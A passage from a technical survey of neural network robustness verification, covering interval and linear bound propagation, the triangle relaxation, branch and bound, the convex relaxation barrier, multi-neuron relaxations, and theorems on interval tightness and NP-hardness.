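Most of the computation goes into finding the ranges l and u. The lines for a hidden neuron depend on its range, so the verifier has to treat every hidden neuron as an output and work back from it before it can bound the real output. For m layers of n neurons, Zhang and colleagues put the total at order m²n³. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 10¹¹ multiplications, compared with about 2 × 10⁷ for intervals. A verifier can avoid most of this work by taking the hidden ranges from intervals, but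 those ranges are wider and make the lines looser. The full method is still practical. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons, and it runs well on graphics processors. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) calls DeepPoly one of the most widely used certifiers based on abstract interpretation.

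### The triangle relaxation

A single lower line wastes information, because an unstable ReLU satisfies two lower bounds at once: h ≥ 0 and h ≥ s. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, keeps both, together with the upper line:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

In a plot of h against s, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). No smaller convex region contains the graph of the ReLU. Singh and colleagues leave out one of the lower bounds in DeepPoly because the number of constraints could grow rapidly during back-substitution. Ehlers avoids substitution and passes all the inequalities to a solver for linear programs, which finds the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints. For the example, the program is:

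maximise 2h₁ − h₂ subject to
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2
h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 2x, h₂ ≤ x + 1

The program's maximum is 1, at x = 0 with h₁ = ½ and h₂ = 0. This is a sound upper bound on the network's real maximum because every real run of the network satisfies all the constraints. But the solution is not a real run, since the network has h₁ = 0 at x = 0. Each neuron stays inside its own triangle, and no constraint requires h₂ to be twice h₁. The verifier again returns "unknown". Constraints that link several neurons, known as cutting planes, can exclude such solutions.

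The triangle relaxation sometimes gives the exact bound. Bunel and colleagues use a network that computes −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂) for inputs between −2 and 2, and ask for a proof that the output stays above −5. Interval arithmetic bounds each term below by −4, which gives a lower bound of −8 for the output. With s = x₁ + x₂, the triangle's two upper lines are (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2. They add up to 4, so the lower bound is −4, which is the true minimum. The paper prints −3, which must be wrong because the output at x₁ = x₂ = 2 is −4. The bound is exact because the minimum lies at the ends of the range of s, where the upper lines meet the ReLUs. In the running example, the relaxed maximum lies at x = 0, in the middle of the range, where the upper line is furthest from the ReLU.

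*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that linear bound propagation is a quick, greedy way to solve a relaxed problem of this kind. With the same hidden ranges, its bound can therefore at best match the linear program's. In the example, the two bounds match when α = ½.

Linear programs take polynomial time, although Ehlers notes that solvers often use the simplex algorithm, which is exponential in the worst case but usually faster in practice. As with linear bounds, computing the hidden neurons' ranges adds to the running time. The tightest ranges need two linear programs per hidden neuron, one for each end of the range, and Salman and colleagues point out that practical networks can have millions of neurons. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. Solving the linear programs exactly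 certified only slightly larger radii than a faster method based on linear bounds, and the smallest perturbation that an attack found was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radii certified by the exact solution. Some of that gap may be due to the attack, which does not always find the nearest violation.

Ehlers also describes a way to get tighter bounds from the same relaxation. The verifier adds the negated property as a constraint, here f(x) ≥ 0.5, and computes the range each variable can still take. The triangle constraints imply f(x) ≤ 1 − |x|, so any counterexample must have x between −½ and ½. New triangles on this narrower range imply f(x) ≤ ½ − |x|, which never exceeds 0.5, so the query is certified. The verifier can use the narrower range because the first round ruled out counterexamples outside it. A report that a verifier "uses the triangle relaxation" is therefore incomplete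 unless it also states how the verifier obtained the ranges.

### Branch and bound

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, set out the standard loop for splitting a query that a single bound cannot settle:

1. Choose a piece of the query from the list, which at the start holds only the whole query.
2. Compute bounds on the output for that piece.
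3. If the bounds prove the property, remove the piece. If they show that it fails there, stop and report a violation.
4. Otherwise split the piece, put the parts on the list and return to step 1.

If the list is empty, the query is certified. Most tools also run an attack during the procedure. The procedure is sound as long as the parts together cover the piece they came from and the bounds on each part are sound. If it stops early, the largest upper bound among the remaining and proved pieces still holds for the whole region.

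The example's input range can be split at x = 0. On [0, 1] neither weighted sum can be negative, so linear bound propagation uses h₁ = x and h₂ = 2x exactly. It multiplies the weights together before applying the range of x, which gives f(x) = 2x − 2x = 0. On [−1, 0] both neurons output zero, so f(x) = 0. The upper bound is 0 on both halves, so the query is certified.

After the same cut, intervals prove the property on [−1, 0] but still fail on [0, 1], where they put h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 2], as before, and the bound is still 2. Both neurons are now linear, so the ReLUs no longer cause any error. The remaining error comes from treating h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both are multiples of the same x. The bound combines the value of 2h₁ at x = 1 with the value of h₂ at x = 0.

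More cuts do tighten the interval bound. On a piece from s to t, with s not negative, the bound is 2(t − s), so intervals prove the property once the pieces of [0, 1] are 0.25 wide. With repeated halving, this requires bounding nine pieces in total, while linear bounds require three. If the limit were 0.01 instead of 0.5, intervals would need 256 final pieces on [0, 1], and linear bounds would still need only one there.

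Boetius and colleagues state that intervals combined with repeated halving of the input give a complete verifier. This requires the property to hold with a margin. The property f(x) ≤ 0 is also true, but the procedure would never finish verifying it, because the bound 2(t − s) stays positive on every piece [s, t] of [0, 1].

#### Splitting inputs or neurons

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds in every layer and is easy to implement. It suits networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and halving the range of each one once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on an unstable neuron instead. One part assumes s ≥ 0, so h = s, and the other assumes s ≤ 0, so h = 0.

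Splitting on s₁ also settles the example. If s₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ ≥ 2x, so f(x) ≤ 0. If s₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, so f(x) ≤ 0. A linear program finds both bounds without splitting the second neuron.

Neuron splitting makes a verifier complete without requiring a margin. Once the sign of every unstable neuron is fixed, the network is linear on that part of the query, and Ehlers observes that a linear program can then solve it exactly. But k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ parts, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. A verifier therefore depends on proving most parts early, when it has fixed the signs of only a few neurons.

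One can also leave the case distinction to a general solver. Bunel and colleagues give an encoding in which a variable δ, either 0 or 1, records whether a neuron is on:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ s − l(1 − δ).

When δ = 0, the constraints force h = 0, and when δ = 1, they force h = s. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it gives the triangle again. So the exact problem differs from the relaxation only in requiring δ to be a whole number. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Ehlers's tool Planet, which came from research on logical solvers, are also forms of branch and bound.

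The order of splitting greatly affects the running time, and therefore coverage under a time limit, but it does not affect soundness. The simplest rule for inputs halves the longest side of the box. A better rule, from Bunel and colleagues, tries splitting each input in turn and uses a quick-to-compute bound to pick the split that improves the bound most. Similarly, they score each neuron by estimating how much splitting it would improve the bound.

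#### Fast bounds with split constraints

Linear programs can include a constraint such as s₁ ≥ 0 directly, but they are slow and hard to run on graphics processors. Plain CROWN is fast but takes its final maximum over the whole input box, including inputs that the split has excluded. Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN solves this problem with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split neuron.

In the unsplit example, CROWN obtained the bound f(x) ≤ 1 − x. If the verifier now considers only the part where x ≥ 0 but has not yet recomputed any lines, the bound's maximum over the box is still 2, at x = −1, which is outside that part. Adding βx with β ≥ 0 to the right-hand side keeps the bound valid wherever x ≥ 0, because the added term is not negative there. With β = 1 the bound becomes f(x) ≤ 1 − x + x = 1, so the excluded input no longer raises the maximum. Recomputing the line for the first neuron, which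 is now linear, lowers the bound further.

Any β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune β and α together by gradient steps. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting problem is equivalent to the linear program with split constraints. The verifier can also tune the hidden ranges, which a typical linear-program verifier keeps fixed, so its bounds may be tighter. Their complete verifier, which became the core of α,β-CROWN, was up to three orders of magnitude faster on standard benchmarks than branch and bound with linear programs.

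### From bounds to coverage

Multiplying the output weights by a random factor a turns the example into a population of networks that compute 2a·h₁ − a·h₂. Every one outputs zero on every input, so every one is safe. Network coverage is therefore the probability that the verifier certifies a network drawn from this population, and it can be computed exactly.

Multiplying the output weights by a multiplies every bound by a. Intervals give the upper bound 2a, which is at most 0.5 when a ≤ 0.25, so they certify 25% of the networks if a is uniform on [0, 1]. A single triangle program gives the bound a and certifies the networks with a ≤ 0.5, or 50%. After one cut at x = 0, linear bounds give 0 for every a and certify all the networks.

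| Method | Upper bound | Coverage, a uniform on [0, 1] | Coverage, a uniform on [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2a | 25% | 12.5% |
| Intervals, cut at 0 | 2a | 25% | 12.5% |
| Intervals, [0, 1] also cut into quarters | a/2 | 100% | 50% |
| Linear bounds, CROWN or DeepPoly slopes | 2a | 25% | 12.5% |
| Linear bounds, α = ½ | a | 50% | 25% |
| Triangle, one linear program | a | 50% | 25% |
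| Linear bounds, cut at 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, only the distribution of a has changed; the verifiers, the specification and the function the networks compute are the same. Half of the networks now have a above 1, where neither intervals nor a single triangle program certifies anything, so both coverages halve. If a were uniform on [0, 20], they would fall to 1.25% and 2.5%, and if a were uniform on [0, 0.25], both would be 100%.

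Even the bottom row's 100% depends on the population, because every network in it bends where the verifier cuts. A network with neurons max(0, x − ½) and max(0, 2x − 1) bends at x = ½ instead. With a = 2, its output is still zero everywhere, but after a cut at 0 the triangle bound on [0, 1] is 1, and linear bounds can do no better there. A second cut at ½ would finish the proof, as would a split on either neuron. Ehlers's repeated tightening would also certify every network in the table, with at most three further rounds for a up to 2.

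A network whose weights are all zero computes the same function as every network in the table, and every method certifies it, since even intervals give an upper bound of 0. Safety depends only on the function a network computes, but whether an incomplete verifier can certify the network also depends on its weights. Verifying the zero network in place of a·f would require first proving that the two agree, which is itself a verification query. Certified training uses this dependence on the weights by guiding a network towards weights that give tight bounds.

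## What can be proved in advance about relaxation-based verifiers

Certification depends on a network's weights as well as on the function it computes. This raises two questions: whether a method can certify any network for a given safe function, and whether it can certify a particular trained network. Theorems on the first question are mostly encouraging, even for intervals, while those on the second are mostly negative. The theorems about particular networks describe worst cases rather than the share of safe networks that a method certifies.

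### Whether a certifiable network exists

Consider the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 from there on. Two networks that compute it are:

p(x) = 1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)
q(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, x))

When x ranges from 0 to 2, the true outputs lie between 0 and 1. For p, interval bounds place max(0, x) between 0 and 2 and max(0, x − 1) between 0 and 1, which allows outputs between −1 and 2. For q, they place the inner ReLU between 0 and 2, so 1 minus it lies between −1 and 1, and the outer ReLU narrows this to exactly 0 to 1. Interval bounds therefore prove that the output never exceeds 1 for q but not for p.

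Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, compare two networks for this function in the same way. They then prove that every continuous function has a counterpart of q, up to a small error. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any δ > 0. Some ReLU network n has interval bounds that satisfy

lower bound on B ≥ (minimum of f on B) − δ
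upper bound on B ≤ (maximum of f on B) + δ

for every box B in that set.

The proof builds n explicitly. It cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and lays a fine grid over the inputs. For each slice, a subnetwork adds up "bumps" and clips the sum at 1. Each bump equals 1 on one box of the grid and drops to 0 just outside it. As in q, clipping keeps the subnetwork's output between 0 and 1 however much precision the intervals lose inside it, so each slice adds an error of at most δ/2. For any box, at most two slices loosen the lower bound and at most two loosen the upper bound, so each bound is off by at most δ.

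A trained network is a continuous function, so the theorem applies to it. If the network meets a specification with a margin greater than δ, there is another network that interval analysis can certify and whose outputs are within δ of the original's.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most activation functions in use, including sigmoid and tanh. The proof uses a function that rises and levels off on both sides, which can be the activation itself or a function built from it. ReLU keeps rising on the right, but max(0, 1 − max(0, −x)), the mirror image of q, is built from ReLUs and levels off on both sides. Multiplying its input by a large number makes it almost a step, and sums of steps can approximate any continuous function.

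These networks are far too large to build. Both constructions grow exponentially with the domain, and for an MNIST image a grid with only three values per pixel already has more than 10³⁷⁴ points. Wang and colleagues also prove that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Their argument uses the problem of finding the smallest and largest output of a network, to within a tolerance, when its outputs lie between 0 and 1. The problem is trivial with a tolerance of ½, because ½ is always an acceptable answer to both, but with any smaller tolerance it is harder than the NP-complete problems. If there were a quick way to rewrite any network into one that intervals analyse accurately, a single interval pass over the new network would solve this problem, so the rewriting itself must be hard.

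### Functions with no exactly analysable network

The approximation theorem allows an error δ, and for some functions no network can reduce it to zero. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, use three points on a line, with negative labels at −2 and 2 and a positive label at 0. The function 1 − |x| has the correct sign around each point at every radius below 1. If it is written as the network 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), interval analysis gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r on the range from −r to r, so it certifies the middle point only for radii below ½. Interval analysis can certify other networks at larger radii, but Mirman and colleagues prove that it cannot certify any ReLU network around all three points at every radius below 1.

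A network that is correct at all these radii must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it equals 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, the interval bounds on its output over some range strictly between them include that value. So the bounds for some range inside (−1, 1) include 0 and cannot prove that the output is positive there.

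Mirman and colleagues offer this result as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of real networks. It rules out less than it seems to, because the radius at which intervals fail depends on the network and may be 0.9999. For any radius below 1 fixed in advance, the approximation theorem gives a network that intervals certify at all three points.

Their theorem on networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive because it applies at a fixed radius α. It concerns networks that output exactly the label at each of the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, where the labels alternate between −1 and 1. With at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (9 for α = ½, 25 for α = 0.1), intervals fail on at least one point for every such network. At every radius below 1, some networks with one hidden layer are robust at all these points. On any of them, the query coverage of intervals is below 100%.

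In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask the same question about tighter relaxations. They study continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks compute, and call a network precisely analysable if the relaxation gives its exact minimum and maximum on every box. For functions of one input, the table shows whether every function of a given type can be computed by such a network.

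| Functions of one input | Intervals | DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convex | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All | No | Open in 2023 | Open in 2023 | Yes |

A multi-neuron relaxation uses constraints that link several neurons in a layer. The step that makes monotone functions work for intervals again nests one ReLU inside another, as in q.

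A tighter relaxation is also exact for more of the networks that compute the same function. A one-layer network for a convex function needs one ReLU per bend, and each ReLU can be active to the left or to the right of its bend. With ten bends, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose the directions. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. If the function has a flat stretch, DeepPoly with lower slope 0 is exact only for the one where every ReLU is inactive on that stretch.

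With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation gives too high a bound for a function as simple as max(x, y), which a network can compute as y + max(0, x − y). On the unit square, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. The bound on the output is then (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every finite ReLU network for max has this problem. Near some point on the diagonal x = y, every ReLU in such a network either does not bend or bends exactly along the diagonal. On a small box there, the triangle relaxation does no better than on y + max(0, x − y), so its bound is too high.

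The method fails here even though the problem is easy. Max never decreases in either input, so its range on any box is given by its values at two corners. But the failure is only one of exactness, because by the approximation theorem, for any δ > 0, some network approximates max to within δ and has interval bounds that are also accurate to within δ.

### One limit for all layerwise relaxations

Until 2019, fast verifiers computed bounds in two ways. Some relaxed each ReLU and maximised the output over the relaxed network, as the triangle program does. Others kept the ReLUs exact but relaxed the connections between layers, letting a neuron's input differ from the value the previous layer supplies and penalising the difference. Any choice of penalties gives a valid bound, and the verifier searches for the best choice. In optimisation theory, the first approach is called primal and the second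 dual.

The network from the previous section, f(x) = 2·max(0, s₁) − max(0, s₂) with s₁ = x and s₂ = 2x, shows how prices work. Its true maximum on [−1, 1] is 0, and the triangle program gives 1. In every real run s₂ = 2s₁, so subtracting s₁ and adding s₂/2 changes nothing:

f = (2·max(0, s₁) − s₁) − (max(0, s₂) − s₂/2) = |s₁| − |s₂|/2.

If the verifier lets s₁ and s₂ vary separately within their ranges, the largest value is 1, reached at s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0. The triangle program gave the same bound.

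Salman and colleagues prove that, for fixed ranges of the hidden neurons, the best Lagrange multipliers always give exactly the bound of the tightest relaxation that treats each activation separately. The theorem covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. It holds because the multipliers split the problem into one small problem per neuron, in which the verifier maximises a linear function over the activation's curve. A linear function has the same maximum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it, which for ReLU is the triangle.

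Like linear bound propagation, the dual methods therefore cannot do better than the triangle program with the tightest hidden ranges that such programs can provide. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It does not apply to methods that split the query, constrain several neurons jointly or use semidefinite programs, a type of convex problem that takes more computation to solve.

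#### How low the ceiling was in 2019

Salman and colleagues measured this ceiling on real networks in the experiment that took over 22 years of processor time. They ran the full linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and compared the results with those of a greedy method that uses linear bounds throughout, a gradient-based attack, and an exact solver limited to 3,600 seconds.

They reported robust error, the share of MNIST test images that the network misclassifies unchanged or after some permitted change. The attack gives a lower bound on this error, and certificates give an upper bound. When the exact solver ran out of time, it gave only a range for the error. Subtracting the exact error from 100% gives the safe share, and subtracting the certified upper bound gives the certified share. Query coverage is the certified share divided by the safe share. In the row for relaxation-based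 training at ε = 0.1, 85.55% of images are safe and the full linear programs certify 82.76%, so coverage is 96.7%.

| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Full linear programs | Greedy | Coverage, full | Coverage, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 | 82–85% | 72–75% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 | 43–67% | 30–47% |
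| Normal | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37–94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 | 4–34% | 1–10% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 | 94–95% | 90–92% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06 | 6.11–11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 | 82–87% | 71–76% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 | 46–59% | 34–44% |
| Adversarial, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 11.51 | 14.36–30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 | 47–58% | 38–47% |
| Relaxation-based | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 | 96.7% | 95.5% |
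| Relaxation-based | 0.2 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 | 98.2% | 91.6% |
| Relaxation-based | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Relaxation-based | 0.4 | 81.85 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 | 97.3% | 72.0% |

Columns three to six give robust error in per cent. All networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons except the one marked, which has a single layer of 500. Adversarial training uses images that an attack has altered, and relaxation-based training uses the bounds of a relaxed verifier.

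Similar gaps in robust error can correspond to very different gaps in coverage. On the networks with relaxation-based training, the greedy method's robust error is about four points higher than that of the full programs at both ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. Its coverage is 7 points lower at ε = 0.2 but 25 points lower at ε = 0.4, because far fewer images are safe at the larger ε.

The exact answer is known only for the four networks with relaxation-based training. Such training makes networks easier to verify, which is partly why the exact solver finished on them. It also makes relaxations tight, so coverage of 97% to 99% cannot be assumed for other networks. For the normally trained network at ε = 0.05, the full programs certified at most about a third of the safe images.

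Salman and colleagues concluded that faster and more accurate layerwise relaxations would not lead to tight verification, though they allowed that training could still produce networks on which relaxations are accurate. Their numbers are now out of date, because verifiers such as α,β-CROWN also split the query into subproblems, which the theorem does not cover.

#### A tighter relaxation of a single neuron

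In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) got past the ceiling within a year while still relaxing one neuron at a time. Their relaxation relates a neuron's output to every input in its weighted sum, whereas the triangle relaxation relates the output only to the sum itself.

In the network for max(x, y), the weighted sum is x − y. The triangle relaxation gives max(0, x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. On the unit square, max(0, x − y) is also at most x, because y is not negative, and at most 1 − y, because x is at most 1. Adding y to both sides of max(0, x − y) ≤ 1 − y gives max(x, y) ≤ 1, the exact bound. These two inequalities depend on x and y separately, so a relaxation that uses only x − y cannot express them.

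A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, but finding the one that the current solution violates most takes time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier can add them as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built a fast propagation method and a slower linear-program method on this idea. They tested both on the first 1,000 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The table shows two of their seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. An attack failed on 842 images for the first network and 831 for the second. Dividing the number of certified images by these counts gives the lowest possible coverage.

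| Method | Normal training: certified | Coverage at least | Seconds per image | Certified training: certified | Coverage at least | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 19% | 0.7 | 652 | 78% | 7.4 |
| New propagation method | 279 | 33% | 8.7 | 691 | 83% | 16.3 |
| Triangle programs | 201 | 24% | 50.5 | 743 | 89% | 24.9 |
| New linear programs | 429 | 51% | 136.7 | 771 | 93% | 102.0 |

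The new propagation method certified more images than the triangle programs on six of the seven networks and was faster on all seven. The earlier limit on what relaxations could certify had depended on how much of a neuron's input they used.

The term "single-neuron" can mislead because Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use it for their own relaxation, while the impossibility result for max applies only to relaxations based on the weighted sum alone.

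### Treating a whole layer jointly

If using more of one neuron's input helps, constraining all the neurons of a layer together might remove the error altogether. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that it does not. Their counterexample has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two neurons in its first layer:

u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
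u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), a second ReLU layer can compute the absolute values.

The two weighted sums in the first layer add up to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 when both neurons are on. When only one is on, it can reach 2 while the other stays at 0. The reachable points (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments along the axes, from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2). f is at least 1 at all these points, so the property f ≥ 0.5 holds.

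Even the tightest convex relaxation of the first layer contains every point between the tips of the spikes, including their midpoint (1, 1), where f = 0. The constraints on the second layer cannot exclude this point, because they describe what the network does with each pair (u₁, u₂), and (1, 1) is a valid input to that layer. The best lower bound is therefore at most 0, and the verifier returns "unknown". Tightening the relaxation within a layer cannot help, because the verifier already treats all the neurons of each layer jointly.

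Mao and colleagues prove that for every input region and every error size, the tightest layerwise relaxation is off by at least that much on some network. Multiplying the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Constraints that span several layers do not help in general either. Even if they span a fixed fraction of the network's depth, say 90%, one can separate the two halves of the counterexample with enough layers that only pass their values on, so that no constraint reaches from one half to the other. Only a relaxation that spans the entire network is always exact. Mao and colleagues have formalised their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

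#### What restores completeness

One remedy that Mao and colleagues describe is to append layers that clip the network's output to its exact range on the input set. The function stays the same on that set, and the relaxed output cannot leave the range. They do not propose this as an algorithm, because it requires knowing the exact range beforehand. They use it to show that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network that the tightest layerwise relaxation bounds exactly, and they contrast this with the impossibility result for max.

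The contrast is weaker than it looks, because clipping helps intervals too. Take the network for max(x, y) on the unit square and clip it at 1:

g = 1 − max(0, 1 − (y + max(0, x − y)))

When x and y both lie between 0 and 1, interval analysis bounds y + max(0, x − y) between 0 and 2, and clipping tightens this to the exact range, 0 to 1. On the smaller square where both inputs lie between 0 and ½, the interval bounds are still 0 to 1, although the true maximum is ½. Clipping therefore makes the bound exact on one chosen region but not on every box, which is the requirement in the impossibility result. The relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues meets that requirement for max, because it describes the convex hull of the single ReLU over its two inputs, and adding the linear term y gives the convex hull of max.

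The practical remedy is to split the input region into pieces. Mao and colleagues show that the tightest layerwise relaxation is exact if the pieces are convex polytopes (regions with flat sides) and remain so after every layer. In the counterexample, splitting on the signs of the two weighted sums divides the reachable points into the triangle, two segments along the axes, and the single point (0, 0). Each of these is convex, and their lower bounds are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the verifier proves f ≥ 0.5.

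In the worst case, branch and bound needs no more pieces with this relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, provided the single-neuron version stops only when no unstable neuron remains. In one example, it needs exponentially fewer pieces than with DeepPoly. But each bound takes much more computation on a large network, so the proof may not be faster even if it needs fewer pieces.

### Width, depth and the looseness of intervals

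Worst-case examples do not show how loose bounds are on typical networks. For intervals, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study this with a ratio they call tightness:

tightness = (width of the exact output range) ÷ (width of the interval bounds).

Tightness is the exact output radius divided by the interval radius, so a tightness of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact. This ratio is easiest to analyse in a network without activation functions, which only multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. For two layers and an input box of radius ε, the exact output radius is |W₂W₁| times ε, and the interval radius is |W₂||W₁| times ε. Interval propagation takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel.

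With random weights, nearly everything cancels. A sum of d independent terms with random signs typically has a size of order √d, while the sum of their absolute values has a size of order d. Mao and colleagues prove that for normally distributed weights with mean zero, the ratio of the average widths is

√π · Γ((d + 1)/2) ÷ (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ 1.25/√d,

where d is the width of the hidden layer and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For d = 500 the ratio is 0.056, so the interval bounds are on average about 18 times too wide.

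Depth makes the bounds much looser. For L layers, the ratio is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With six layers of width 500, the bounds are at least 5,000 times too wide. Starting from smaller weights does not help, because it shrinks both widths by the same factor. Adding ReLUs to a wide two-layer network raises the ratio only by a factor of about √2. In measurements on randomly initialised convolutional networks, the ratio also falls with width and depth.

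Training can change this greatly. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after training on interval bounds. Both values are for very small input boxes, where few neurons change state. They also prove, for networks without activations and under conditions on the gradients, that the robustness part of the interval training objective pushes tightness up.

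They then varied the architecture under interval training. Tightness fell as the number of layers grew from 3 to 7, then rose as it grew to 13. The share of training images that intervals certified peaked at 7 layers. With more layers, keeping the bounds usable required restricting the weights so strongly that the networks fitted the data less well. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width gradually lowered tightness, while the certified share kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. On test images, doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% at ε = 2/255 but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at ε = 8/255.

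Networks can be certified even when their tightness is low. A method that uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty reached a tightness of 0.033 but a certified accuracy of 62.0% at 2/255, compared with 51.3% for full interval training. Verifiers with tighter bounds than interval analysis can certify such networks.

### Whether any theorem gives a coverage fraction

None of these papers proves what fraction of the safe networks in a population a verifier certifies. The approximation theorems show that certifiable networks exist, but not how often training produces them. The barrier theorems compare methods or show that a failure exists, and a verifier with one failure could still certify 99.9% of safe networks, or none.

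Tightness comes closer to determining coverage, but coverage also depends on how far the networks' outputs are from the limit. In a network without activations, interval bounds are centred correctly but too wide. With a tightness of 0.056, they certify a network only if its output at the centre of the input box is about 18 times as far from the limit as safety requires. Coverage would therefore be 100% in a population where every safe network had 20 times the required distance, and zero in one where none had more than 17 times.

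For random weights, one can complete the calculation. Consider networks with one input, d hidden neurons and no activations:

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d)·x, with x between −1 and 1.

Each a comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each b from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The property is f(x) ≤ 2. The true maximum is the absolute value of the sum in brackets. For large d this sum is close to a standard normal variable, so about 95% of the networks are safe. The interval bound is |a₁b₁| + … + |a_d b_d|, which averages (2/π)√d. For d = 500 that is 14.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the bound is practically never 2 or less and the network coverage of intervals is almost exactly zero. This coverage tends to zero as d grows. Linear bound propagation certifies every safe network because it multiplies the weights before it takes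 absolute values.

This calculation works because the true maximum and the bound are both simple sums of independent terms. In a trained ReLU network, the weights depend on the data and on each other. None of these papers derives the joint distribution of the maximum and the bound for such networks, so their coverage has to be measured.

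## What general impossibility results say about coverage

The theorems about relaxations don't rule out a verifier that uses another method to certify every safe network quickly. Results from complexity theory apply to all verifiers, and they show that no fast, sound verifier can certify every safe network, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. Several recent papers claim stronger limits, but some of these claims fail for verifiers that read a network's weights.

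### Why exact verification is hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the size of its input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" has a short proof that such an algorithm can check. Deciding whether a network is unsafe is in NP, since an input that breaks the specification proves that the network is unsafe. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

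Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete by turning logical formulas into networks. In the problem called 3-SAT, a formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and it computes "not c" as 1 − c. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the three terms of a clause, one ReLU evaluates it:

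y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

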